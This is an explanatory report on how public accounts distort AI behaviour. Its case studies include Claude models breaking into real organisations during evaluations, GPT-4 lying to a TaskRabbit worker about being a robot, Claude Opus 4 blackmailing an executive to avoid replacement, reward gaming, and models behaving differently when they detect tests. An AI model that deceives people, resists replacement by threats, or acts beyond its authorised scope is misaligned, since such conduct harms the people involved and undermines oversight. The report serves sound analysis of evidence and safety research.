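# Inaccurate public accounts of AI systems in use, and their effect on safety debate and policy

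## What counts as an inaccurate account of an AI system in use?

Most people learn what artificial intelligence (AI) systems have done from public accounts such as company posts, news stories, database entries and the preambles of laws. A good account is based on the record closest to the event, such as a transcript of the system's actions, a test report, a dataset, an investigation or a court filing. An account is inaccurate if it contradicts that record, or if it leaves out something that would change what a careful reader concludes, even when every sentence in it is true.

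An inaccurate account can overstate or understate what a system did, and either error can lead a government or a buyer to a bad decision. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, warns against both "uncritically dismissive" and "uncritically optimistic" readings of progress.

### Real use, tests and stories

A deployment is the use of an AI system for real purposes. For example, a welfare agency that lets software allocate benefits has deployed that software. An evaluation is a test of a model's abilities or behaviour, often in an artificial setting that testers design to provoke a particular response. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported evaluations in which AI models resorted to blackmail in scenarios the company had built.

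In a simulation, nothing the system acts on is real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one in which a second language model made up the result of every command, so the model under test attacked infrastructure that did not exist. In a thought experiment, no system runs. In 2023, US Air Force Colonel Tucker Hamilton told a conference in Britain about an AI-powered drone that "killed" its operator. The drone was hypothetical. Hamilton later admitted to having misspoken, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*.

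An evaluation can do real damage. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. In the worst case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. It is inaccurate to call this "only a test" or to imply that a customer's copy of Claude did it. Axios' headline *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) makes clear both that the systems were real and that the models were being tested.

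Test results do not reliably show how a model behaves in deployment either. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can now distinguish testing from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. A model may therefore behave better or worse in use than under test.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a low-autonomy system as one that often stops for approval, and a high-autonomy system as one that decides and executes by itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, borrows a scale based on the user's role, which ranges from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The Index counts a system as autonomous if it reliably makes three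 tool calls (uses of outside software) unaided and accepts a task without step-by-step instructions, even if it still depends on the user for critical decisions. A headline about an "autonomous agent" could therefore refer to a product whose user makes every important choice, or to one that nobody supervises.

### Incidents and hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has tried to fix the vocabulary for harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. Four kinds of harm count:

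- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, which takes in financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation.

An AI hazard is an event of the same sort that could plausibly lead to an incident. This scheme counts near misses as hazards. Other incident databases treat near misses differently, so counts from two databases may not be comparable.

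The OECD definition of an AI incident does not require deployment. Perset and Aranda point out that training a model on proprietary material could infringe copyright before anyone uses the model. It is also an incident if a system breaks into a real company during a test. Readers can therefore infer from the label "AI incident" that harm occurred, but not in what setting or how much the system did unaided.

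### From original document to policy paper

A story about AI typically starts in one document and passes through a press release, a news report and a database entry before it reaches a policy paper. The wording changes along the way, as it did in accounts of the Claude break-ins.

The original documents here are transcripts that record each command the models issued and the reasoning they wrote alongside it. Few outsiders can read them. Anthropic has published one and said in July that it could not yet release the others because it had to protect the organisations affected. Original documents can also change after publication. Anthropic added a changelog to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on an earlier model, three days after publishing it. One correction clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of the company's monitoring system, not the whole system. Even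 a careful reader of the first version could have overstated the testing.

When a company writes a press release, it chooses what to include and how to describe it. Anthropic wrote in its 31 August post that it had "paused higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models for several weeks". RL (reinforcement learning) is training by trial and reward, and an environment is a practice task. Most of this training had already resumed.

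News reports leave out details. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) is fair for a headline, but it doesn't specify the kind of training or model. Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*, which covered the July disclosure, attributed the events to "a configuration error" during "internal testing", a phrase that leaves out Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment had the fault.

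*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes the pause as "a temporary halt in AI training". It omits the word "some", so a reader could suppose that Anthropic stopped all training. The entry gives misconfigured test environments as the cause, although Anthropic's August post also blamed two faults in the models' behaviour. It also lists the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", when the models' task was to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden string.

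According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a language model writes each event's summary from three news articles when the event enters the monitor, and the system gathers further articles for four days. The OECD does not independently verify the information, and the procedure does not include checking it against a transcript.

Policy papers draw on collections like this one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used reports from the separate AI Incident Database to sort harms into six mechanisms, and concluded that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is. That finding counts against rules that use computing power as a stand-in for danger, but it depends on how accurate the entries are and which events people reported. Someone who reads only the totals can't see that an entry left out a qualifier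 such as "some".

### Five kinds of error

An account has the *wrong setting* when it presents a test as a real event, or a real event as a test. The drone story spread as an Air Force test when it was a thought experiment. The War Zone added the correction to its article, but the web address still contains the words "air force test". An account can also understate what happened by treating a real intrusion as simulated because the exercise was supposed to be.

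*Wrong agent* accounts misstate who did the work. Leaving out human help makes a system look more autonomous than it was, and inventing human help makes it look less autonomous. The Claude break-ins could be misreported in both ways. They happened in an exercise that went wrong, in which people had instructed the models to break into a target. An account that omits this instruction makes it seem that the models decided to attack on their own. An account in which hackers steered Claude step by step would be just as wrong, because Anthropic reported in September that each run then continued for roughly 10 to 34 hours with no human turns between the model's actions.

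A *wrong number* is often a true figure given without the context needed to interpret it, such as crashes without the miles driven, or a percentile without the group it ranks against. Anthropic's July review found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, about one in 23,500. Reporting only the six could make break-ins look common. By September the company had searched roughly 481 million transcripts and knew of seven such runs. But those transcripts included many tests and training tasks unrelated to hacking, so dividing by the total would make break-ins look far rarer than they were in the relevant tests.

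Some accounts are inaccurate because they give a wrong figure. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and only one or two agents were at first thought to have taken part. Investigators later counted about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI had confirmed the investigators' figures.

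An account that gives the *wrong cause* can shift blame onto a system or away from it. The OECD entry names only the configuration as the cause, which understates the models' part. Saying that Claude escaped from a sealed test environment would overstate its part, because Claude used a connection that people had left open. OpenAI's models did escape from one, through a previously unknown software flaw.

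An account has *wrong certainty* when it states a tentative finding as fact. In August Anthropic wrote that its models "may have" interpreted signs of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing in the simulation. An account that dropped the "may" would make this error. The September assessment reported that studies of one model's internal activity "weakly suggested" a mismatch, in some cases, between its statements and its internal state, and "Claude lied" would be a poor summary of that. Too much certainty can also reassure readers. The July post stated as fact that Claude believed the systems it first encountered were part of the exercise, when the evidence for the belief was what the model had written.

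### Error, exaggeration, deception and disagreement

None of these five mistakes implies bad faith. Hamilton admitted that his was an error. Exaggeration overstates something real, and it is usually hard to prove that the speaker knew better. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) cites Elon Musk, who called self-driving almost a solved problem in 2015 and has repeatedly had to qualify such claims since. Calling an account deliberate deception requires evidence that someone knew it was false. Thais's example is the Chinese technology company Baidu, which cheated on a well-known image-recognition benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) to get better figures for its marketing.

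Thais defines AI hype as claims about performance or capability, or descriptions of systems, that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support. This definition also covers unsupported claims that understate what a system can do. Thais makes one in the same paper, writing that only a handful of prototype self-driving vehicles had undergone tests on public roads, when Waymo had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix some years earlier.

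Honest disagreement over words is a separate matter, because the two sides can agree on every fact. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a program that plays the board game Go as working "without human knowledge". Thais objects that people who understood the game built the whole system. Both descriptions are defensible, since the program learned from no human games and humans designed it. (Thais calls the program AlphaZero. The 2017 paper with that phrase in its title describes its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.)

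Official vocabulary is no more settled. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared definitions of "agentic AI" in eleven regulatory and industry documents and found technical inaccuracies in every one. OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves that term for groups of coordinated agents and uses "AI agent" for a single system. A journalist who treats the two terms as synonyms has not made a factual error, though some readers will picture a group of programs where there was only one. Restating the event without the contested word helps distinguish a dispute about wording from one about facts. If the parties still disagree about what happened, at least one of them is wrong.

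### When a reasonable first account turns out wrong

Anthropic began its review on 23 July 2026, identified three incidents the next day and published a post about them on 30 July. It concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its makers intend. That conclusion fitted the evidence available at the time. A prompt had misinformed the models, and long stretches of their reasoning described the targets as simulated. The company described the post as its current understanding and promised updates.

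By September Anthropic had revised its explanation and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Researchers had re-run Claude Mythos 5, the model in the case that worried them most, from various points in its transcript with the evidence altered. Clearer signs of a real network did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company had also found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that the July search had missed. Experiments like the re-runs take weeks, and waiting for them would have delayed telling the public and other laboratories about the incidents.

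Anthropic has since conceded that its July post should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on the model's own statements. That fault was avoidable, because Anthropic could have known this on 30 July. The post's provisional finding about cause was reasonable on that date, but a writer who repeats it now without the September revision is wrong.

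## When reports said a machine acted on its own, what did the original documents show?

Four stories come up often in arguments about machines that act on their own: a drone hunted soldiers in Libya, an American drone killed its operator in a simulation, GPT-4 hired a worker and lied about being human, and Claude blackmailed an executive who was about to shut it down. Three grew out of something that happened, but in all four the version most people know goes beyond what the closest record supports. The errors differ, so a correction that fits one story would distort another.

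### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter made by STM, a Turkish state-owned defence company. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that waits over an area until it finds a target, then dives onto it. A person can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. In March 2020, during Libya's civil war, the Tripoli government, supported by Turkish weapons, launched an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's troops.

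The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described the fighting in a 548-page report, sent to the Security Council with a *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya*. The report became famous for two sentences, which Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross. In the first, the Panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops had been "hunted down and remotely engaged". It named the attackers as unmanned combat aerial vehicles "or" lethal autonomous weapons, and gave the Kargu-2 as an example of an autonomous weapon.

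Unmanned combat aerial vehicles are ordinary armed drones, flown by a pilot on the ground, so the "or" makes the sentence literally true even if piloted drones carried out every one of those attacks. A paragraph later, however, the Panel wrote "and" when it described retreating units under "continual harassment" from both kinds of weapon. The Panel therefore probably believed that the Kargu-2 took part, but it never stated that a Kargu-2 picked its own target.

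The second sentence comes closest to saying that a machine acted on its own. It describes the autonomous weapons as programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which the Panel called a true "fire, forget and find" capability. But a weapon programmed to work without a link to its operator may still have one, and the Panel did not say whether an operator was connected during any particular attack.

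The report also does not state whether a Kargu-2 killed or injured anyone. Its phrase "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air-defence missile systems. James Vincent's article for The Verge, which Rešlová also reprints, was one of the more careful accounts. Vincent noted that the Panel had not said outright that autonomous machines killed people, but he had already applied "significant casualties" to Haftar's forces rather than to the missile systems.

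The passage drew wide attention only after New Scientist and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported it in May 2021. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) kept the uncertainty in its headline and noted that the report did not mention casualties. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* also had a tentative headline, but its opening sentence stated as fact that a drone able to choose its own targets had attacked soldiers. The next sentence added the qualifier "If confirmed". Aviation Week's headline was "UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode". DroneXL's *First person killed by Turkish killer drone* reported a death that the Panel had not recorded.

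The clearest alteration is in a statement from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that was pressing diplomats for a treaty at the time. *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* quotes the Panel's sentence with an ellipsis after "remotely engaged". The ellipsis omits the mention of ordinary drones and the word "or", so the quotation reads as a plain finding that autonomous weapons did the hunting.

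STM advertised the drone as carrying machine-learning software that could engage moving or stationary targets, including people. But after the UN report became news, the company's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, denied that the drone attacks autonomously and said that an operator has to press a button, according to EurAsian Times. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish defence official Ismail Demir made the same denial but conceded that Turkey could field the capability if it chose to. Anonymous Turkish military sources gave Al-Monitor (2021) the most specific account. They confirmed that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times, and said that the drones found their own way to the target area, where operators on the ground decided on each strike. The sources had an obvious interest in saying this.

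*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that it would be hard to verify whether a drone chose its own target. Soldiers who watch a drone dive at them see the same thing whether a person or a program chose the target. Taking apart a captured drone doesn't always show what it can do, let alone what it did on a given day. UNIDIR puts little trust in contractors' boasts about artificial intelligence or in bad actors' assurances that a human is always in the loop. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, added that the same battle involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so even a death would be hard to attribute to one weapon.

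Part of the dispute was over what counts as a killer robot. If the term covers any machine that attacks without human oversight, it includes land mines and Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, decades before the drone in Libya. The Harpy loiters for up to nine hours and dives onto any radar that switches on. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations told The New York Times that neither loitering munitions nor claims about their autonomy were new. Zachary Kallenborn, whose Bulletin article helped to start the coverage, thought that a weapon using machine learning to pick out people would be a real change, because such software makes mistakes that a radar-seeking weapon cannot. Both agreed that the report didn't establish how the drone had behaved. In Kallenborn's words, it "heavily implies, but does not state" that the drone attacked autonomously.

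This overstates what is certain, and later accounts have not settled the matter. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (June 2021), a legal analysis from West Point, noted that the UN report does not say for certain that such systems killed people. OECD's *AI-Powered KARGU Drones Deployed and Exported for Lethal Military Use* (2025), a machine-written database entry, calls the drone capable of lethal strikes without direct human control, but adds nothing about what happened in March 2020. A careful writer can say that the Kargu-2 flew in Libya and that a UN panel described it as programmed to attack without a link to its operator, but not that it carried out the first killing by a robot or that no such killing happened.

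### The Air Force drone

No test report exists for the American story because, according to everyone who would know, there was no test. The earliest record is a written summary of a two-day Royal Aeronautical Society summit in 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story there and warned the audience against relying too much on AI.

In the scenario, an AI system had the job of destroying surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator sometimes told it to stop. The system killed the operator, who was keeping it from its objective. Once it had learned not to do that, it attacked the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Journalists had some reason to believe the account, because the summary presented it as a simulation and the man describing it was in charge of AI testing. However, several defence and AI experts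 told the BBC early on that they were very sceptical.

The Air Force's spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, told Full Fact that the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" and that people seemed to have taken Hamilton's anecdote out of context. On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society added to its website that Hamilton admitted he had misspoken and that the thought experiment came from outside the military. These two explanations don't fit together well. If the remarks lost their context, whoever wrote the summary was at fault, but if Hamilton misspoke, the summary may have accurately recorded his mistake. Nobody has identified where outside the military the thought experiment came from.

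Full Fact could not check every simulation that the Air Force or its partners may have run, so the denial rests partly on the Air Force's word. But the only source for the claim has withdrawn it, which leaves no evidence that the event took place.

Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment, but maintained that it would not need to in order to see that this was "a plausible outcome". There is decent evidence that AI systems can earn their reward in ways nobody wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers, many of them cases of this kind. In one, agents being trained to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II learned to walk off the battlefield, because the game's built-in AI then took over, and that was easier than learning to fight. The researchers had to change the rules at the edge of the map.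 A drone rewarded for destroying missile sites, with no penalty for attacking its own side, would have the same kind of fault.

Even so, the thought experiment's result depends on very poor engineering. The designers must forget to penalise the software for attacking its operator, then add a penalty for that alone, and at both stages let the software fire without permission. The thought experiment illustrates a known problem but doesn't show how likely that problem is in a real weapon.

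This account gets the setting very wrong. Its warning about poorly specified goals still holds, but the StarCraft agents are better evidence for it than the drone.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, test whether the model could gather money and computing power and copy itself. OpenAI's report on the model's risks included an excerpt from one of those tests. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight.

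Vice acknowledged at the time that some details were unclear. Futurism's *No, I'm not a robot* called the episode a terrifying example of an algorithm able to escape human control. ARC Evals, the team that ran the test, later published the details in *The TaskRabbit example*, a six-page annotated transcript.

The researchers had supplied nearly everything. Their opening prompt told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted to use 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee, and that opening an account there required solving one. It then told the model to hire a human to open the account. It also provided a TaskRabbit login, an email address, a phone number, a debit card with $250 on it and a name, Mary Brown, labelled as fake.

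GPT-4 had no browser either. It wrote commands such as "click on Log in", and a researcher carried them out, then typed back a description of the page. The team admits it was "fairly forgiving" when a command was ambiguous. The model itself wrote the job description, offered $20, chose a worker from the list and answered the worker's questions. At 7:28 p.m. the worker reported that the account was ready. Nobody had asked whether Mary was a robot, so the model completed the task in its prompt without having to deny being one.

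The famous exchange came later, when the model tried to check that the account worked and the login page showed it a CAPTCHA. It wrote that it would delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would have been useless. A researcher deleted that step and wrote a replacement in the model's voice, saying roughly that it could not solve CAPTCHAs but the worker could. GPT-4 acted on this and sent the worker a screenshot. The worker's answer led only to a second CAPTCHA, and when the model went back with that one, the worker had already asked whether it was a robot.

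By then it was 8:09, about 40 minutes after the account was ready. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning, "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and decided to invent an excuse. It denied being a robot and blamed poor eyesight for its trouble with the pictures. The worker solved the second puzzle. GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10% tip, went back to the login page and found that the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher did not want to trouble the worker again and ended the run before GPT-4 got into the account.

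This is a "wrong agent" error. People supplied the plan, the platform, the money and the decisive hint, but most retellings attribute them to the model. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made this point using ARC's first, shorter report. In *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, thinkingaides summarises the analysis as showing that GPT-4 had massive human support. The correction has not spread widely. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) still offers the episode as an example of a model that autonomously devised a plan "with minimum human intervention". The one-sentence description in the AI Incident Database's entry also omits the human help.

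ARC's overall conclusion from the autonomy test that produced the best-known anecdote about GPT-4 has been reported even less. According to Dharna and colleagues, ARC judged that GPT-4 could not replicate itself because it made things up and its longer plans failed.

Some of the corrections go too far. The thinkingaides post says ARC's staff directed the model to log in to the account, but the transcript shows that the model checked it unprompted. *AI Deception* (2023) cites Mitchell for the statement that an evaluator gave hints "several times". The six pages mark one human-written reasoning step, and the rest of the help was in the opening prompt and the browsing. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK's AI Security Institute, rightly objects that people quote the story without mentioning who suggested TaskRabbit. It also says that nobody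 can tell whether the researchers hinted at the lie, because the transcript is not public. The transcript was public, but the objection is partly right about the prompts, since ARC withheld their exact wording.

The original story is fairly accurate about the lie. The transcript marks the text that the researcher wrote, and the excuse is not part of it. *AI Deception* argues on this basis that nobody steered the model into lying, and Dharna and colleagues, who stress how much of the rest was staged, also call the lie the model's choice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains why the lie matters: the model's output took into account that it was a machine and that this was worth hiding, it planned a deception, and the deception worked on a real person. The worker was not playing a part, which is easy to forget when the episode is described as "just a test".

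The episode is still limited evidence. The researchers had already told the model to use a fake name, so some concealment was part of the task before the worker asked anything. It was also only one conversation, which shows that GPT-4 could produce a strategic lie without anyone suggesting one, but not how often it would. Summerfield and colleagues compare this kind of evidence to the sign-language research on chimpanzees in the 1970s, when scientists collected impressive moments without counting how often the animals produced nonsense.

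### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail email

The blackmail story is the best documented of the four, and in the original document Anthropic argues for taking the result seriously. The company mentioned the behaviour when it released Claude 4 in 2025, and this drew so much attention that it published a full study that June. The study opens with a note that the people and companies in it are fictional and that nobody was harmed.

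In the main scenario, the model plays "Alex", an AI agent that controls the email at a fictional firm called Summit Bridge. Its instructions are to serve American interests. The emails show that the company is changing direction and that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at five o'clock and install a replacement with different goals. They also show that Johnson is having an affair. In a demonstration, an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, listed its options, weighed them and sent Johnson a veiled threat.

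Anthropic had deliberately removed the models' other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that any successor would do the same thing as Johnson. The company wanted misbehaving models to misbehave in the same way so that the rates would be easier to compare. The researchers also revised the prompts repeatedly to make harmful behaviour more likely in two of their own models, Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4.

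In the text version of this scenario, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. So did Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta reached 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 79%, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did not blackmail at all until the researchers made a small addition to the prompt. Several variations show what drove the figure for Opus 4:

| Condition | Blackmail rate, Claude Opus 4 |
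|---|---|
| Threat of replacement and conflicting goals | 96% |
| The same, with an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% |
| Threat of replacement only | 86% |
| Neither threat nor conflict | 0% |

The bottom row is the most important one to include in a retelling. When the affair was still in the inbox but the models had no reason to act on it, none of them blackmailed anyone. "Claude blackmails people 96% of the time" is therefore a wrong number in the sense of the previous section, because it gives a true figure without its conditions. The retelling in which Claude threatened a real engineer to save itself also gets the setting wrong. Summerfield and colleagues complain that the press often greets such studies with great fanfare and references to SkyNet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

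Some of the exaggeration came from Anthropic itself, which wrote that the model's scheme in the Sonnet 3.6 demonstration "emerged entirely from its own reasoning about its goals". That is a strong claim about a scenario whose writers had kept adjusting it until it produced the behaviour. No prompt told the model to blackmail anyone, but the people who wrote the emails had supplied the motive, the secret and the deadline, and had made sure that nothing else looked likely to work.

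Summerfield and colleagues think the result tells us relatively little about real use. They argue that a contrived story shows that a model can produce the behaviour, but gives hardly any evidence of how often it would do so when ordinary options are open. They also suspect that some of these experiments measure willingness to follow the plot. They are less fair about disclosure, writing that Anthropic admitted in its supplementary materials to narrowing the model's choices, when the main post has a section headed "Making the harmful behavior necessary".

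Anthropic's best reply is an experiment in which it told Opus 4 to work out first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. In 500 runs, the model said the situation was real about a fifth of the time. It blackmailed in 55.1% of those runs, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in a test. If the model were merely playing along with an obvious fiction, one would expect the reverse. The inference is shaky, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect whatever produces its behaviour. Still, the result counts against the view that the blackmail was all role-play, as does the fact that so many other companies' models also blackmailed, even though the prompts were tuned to Claude.

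The 96% figure is out of date. In May 2026 Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had achieved a perfect score on the test, meaning that none ever resorted to blackmail. The company attributes the earlier behaviour mainly to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat and included very little on acting as an agent with tools. The longer version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that in such a scenario the model fell back on what it had absorbed from its general training text and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story about an AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

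A perfect score on the blackmail test can mean several things. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that this training reduces blackmail on the test without much improving behaviour elsewhere, and that it makes the test unreliable for detecting misbehaviour. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors. Those later models were not trained on scenarios like the test, so their scores are better evidence of how they behave in general.

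Kutasov and colleagues favour a method that also looks less like drilling the model on the tests. They trained Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Training on a small set of these conversations reduced misbehaviour on three staged tests as much as training on a set 28 times larger that closely copied the tests.

Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose initial training predated the blackmail study, so that training could not have included accounts of it. The newest models' training may have, which leaves some doubt about their results. Anthropic also says its checks cannot yet rule out that Claude would take a catastrophic action on its own in some other situation. The claim that Claude blackmails is therefore out of date for current models on this test, but saying that Anthropic fixed the problem would go further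 than Anthropic does.

The reassurance in the 2025 study is also dated. Anthropic wrote then that it knew of no case of this kind of behaviour in real deployments. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new kinds of misconduct in further simulations. It also cites a case from outside the laboratory, in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code.

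## How much human work lies behind systems sold as automatic?

In the TaskRabbit test, researchers did much of the work that later retellings credited to GPT-4. It is easy to make the same mistake about commercial products, and a company looking for investors may encourage it. AI washing means exaggerating how much a product uses AI or how far it runs without people. Press coverage also leads readers to the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that a product's AI was never real because people in India or the Philippines work on it.

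Many AI products have people working behind them, so discovering those people settles very little. It matters much more what they do:

- Labellers mark up examples for a model to learn from, such as video frames of a hand taking a jar off a shelf. A company can employ a thousand of them while its product serves every customer unaided.
- Checkers examine a sample of finished work to measure how often the system gets it wrong. By then the system has already done the task.
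- Helpers step in when the system is unsure. A system that needs them once in a thousand tasks is far more capable than one that needs them for most.
- Some workers simply do the task. The software takes the customer's request, passes it to a person and hands back the result.

For an investor, the two kinds of work differ mainly in cost. A company whose staff do the task must hire more of them as sales grow, whereas a labeller's work can improve the product for every customer at once. The jobs also overlap. If a worker corrects a doubtful receipt and the company then trains its model on the correction, that worker has both helped with the task and labelled data, and the company can mention the labelling and omit the help without saying anything false.

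### Nate and Presto

Nate was a shopping app that promised to let people "skip the checkout". After one tap, it was supposed to choose the size, fill in the address and payment details, and complete the purchase on any shop's website. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that it did this without human intervention, except in some "edge cases".

In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that the real automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. Saniger had raised more than $40 million. Prosecutors also allege that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation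 rate and told staff that the figure was a trade secret, which would be hard to explain as an honest mistake. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, filed a parallel civil suit. Saniger is presumed innocent unless convicted. The Information, a technology news site, had reported in 2022 that Nate was using human labour instead of AI (Fortune, 2025).

Even in Nate's case, "it was all people" is a slight exaggeration. According to the indictment, Nate had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, and in late 2021 its engineers built bots that completed some of the purchases. Saniger had previously dismissed such programs as "dumb bots".

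Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, which takes orders at drive-through restaurants. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how the company's own version worked. Software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to workers abroad, mostly in the Philippines and India. A worker entered the order, and the software read a confirmation back to the customer. In the original version, a worker entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed a worker about 70% of the time.

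Presto nevertheless reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. It counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff, so an order that someone typed in on another continent was recorded as needing no intervention. Several executives saw the problem, and one complained in January 2023 that the company was not telling investors that "AI is doing NONE of the work". That was also an exaggeration, since the software transcribed the speech, but it was much closer to the truth than what investors had heard.

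In November 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation, Presto corrected its earlier account, disclosing that over 70% of orders required a human agent. Four weeks later it clarified that this figure applied only to the few restaurants in the pilot, and that at most of the others every order required one.

The SEC ended the case in January 2025 with a cease-and-desist order. It imposed no fine after considering Presto's finances and cooperation, and Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. A company can break the main rule involved through negligence alone, so the order does not establish deliberate fraud, which Saniger is accused of. That month, Presto (2025) announced new owners and $18 million in new capital, and again advertised its technology as a way to automate order-taking. A company could say the same of a product that handles three orders in ten by itself, so the description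 tells readers little unless the company also reports the share of orders its product handles by itself.

### Amazon's Just Walk Out shops

In a Just Walk Out shop, customers take what they want and leave. Amazon uses cameras and sensors to work out who took what, then sends a receipt. In April 2024, Amazon said it would remove the system from its American grocery shops, and an earlier investigation by The Information reached a much larger audience. That investigation, Wayt's *How Amazon's Big Bet on ‘Just Walk Out’ Stumbled*, described a team struggling to control costs. Retail Insight Network quotes its finding that, as of mid-May 2022, the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, against an internal target of 20 to 50.

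The figure changed as it spread. *Amazon's ‘Just Walk Out’ Technology Is an Illusion*, a Pixel Envy blog post, quotes Gizmodo's version, in which Amazon had "simply moved" its cashiers off-site and "they watched you as you shopped". The original figure doesn't imply that anyone was watching live. Gizmodo also turned the 700 reviews into 70% of sales, but if one basket can prompt several reviews, the share of sales that people looked at would be lower.

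Amazon (2024) called the reports erroneous. The company wrote that its staff label shopping data to improve the models and do not watch live video to generate receipts, which the algorithms produce automatically. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave a fuller account that is not entirely consistent with this. In an interview with Del Rey (2024), *Amazon's co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*, he said that people also review some videos as part of producing the receipt, particularly when the system's confidence is low. Kumar put the share at "a very small percentage" and declined to give the number.

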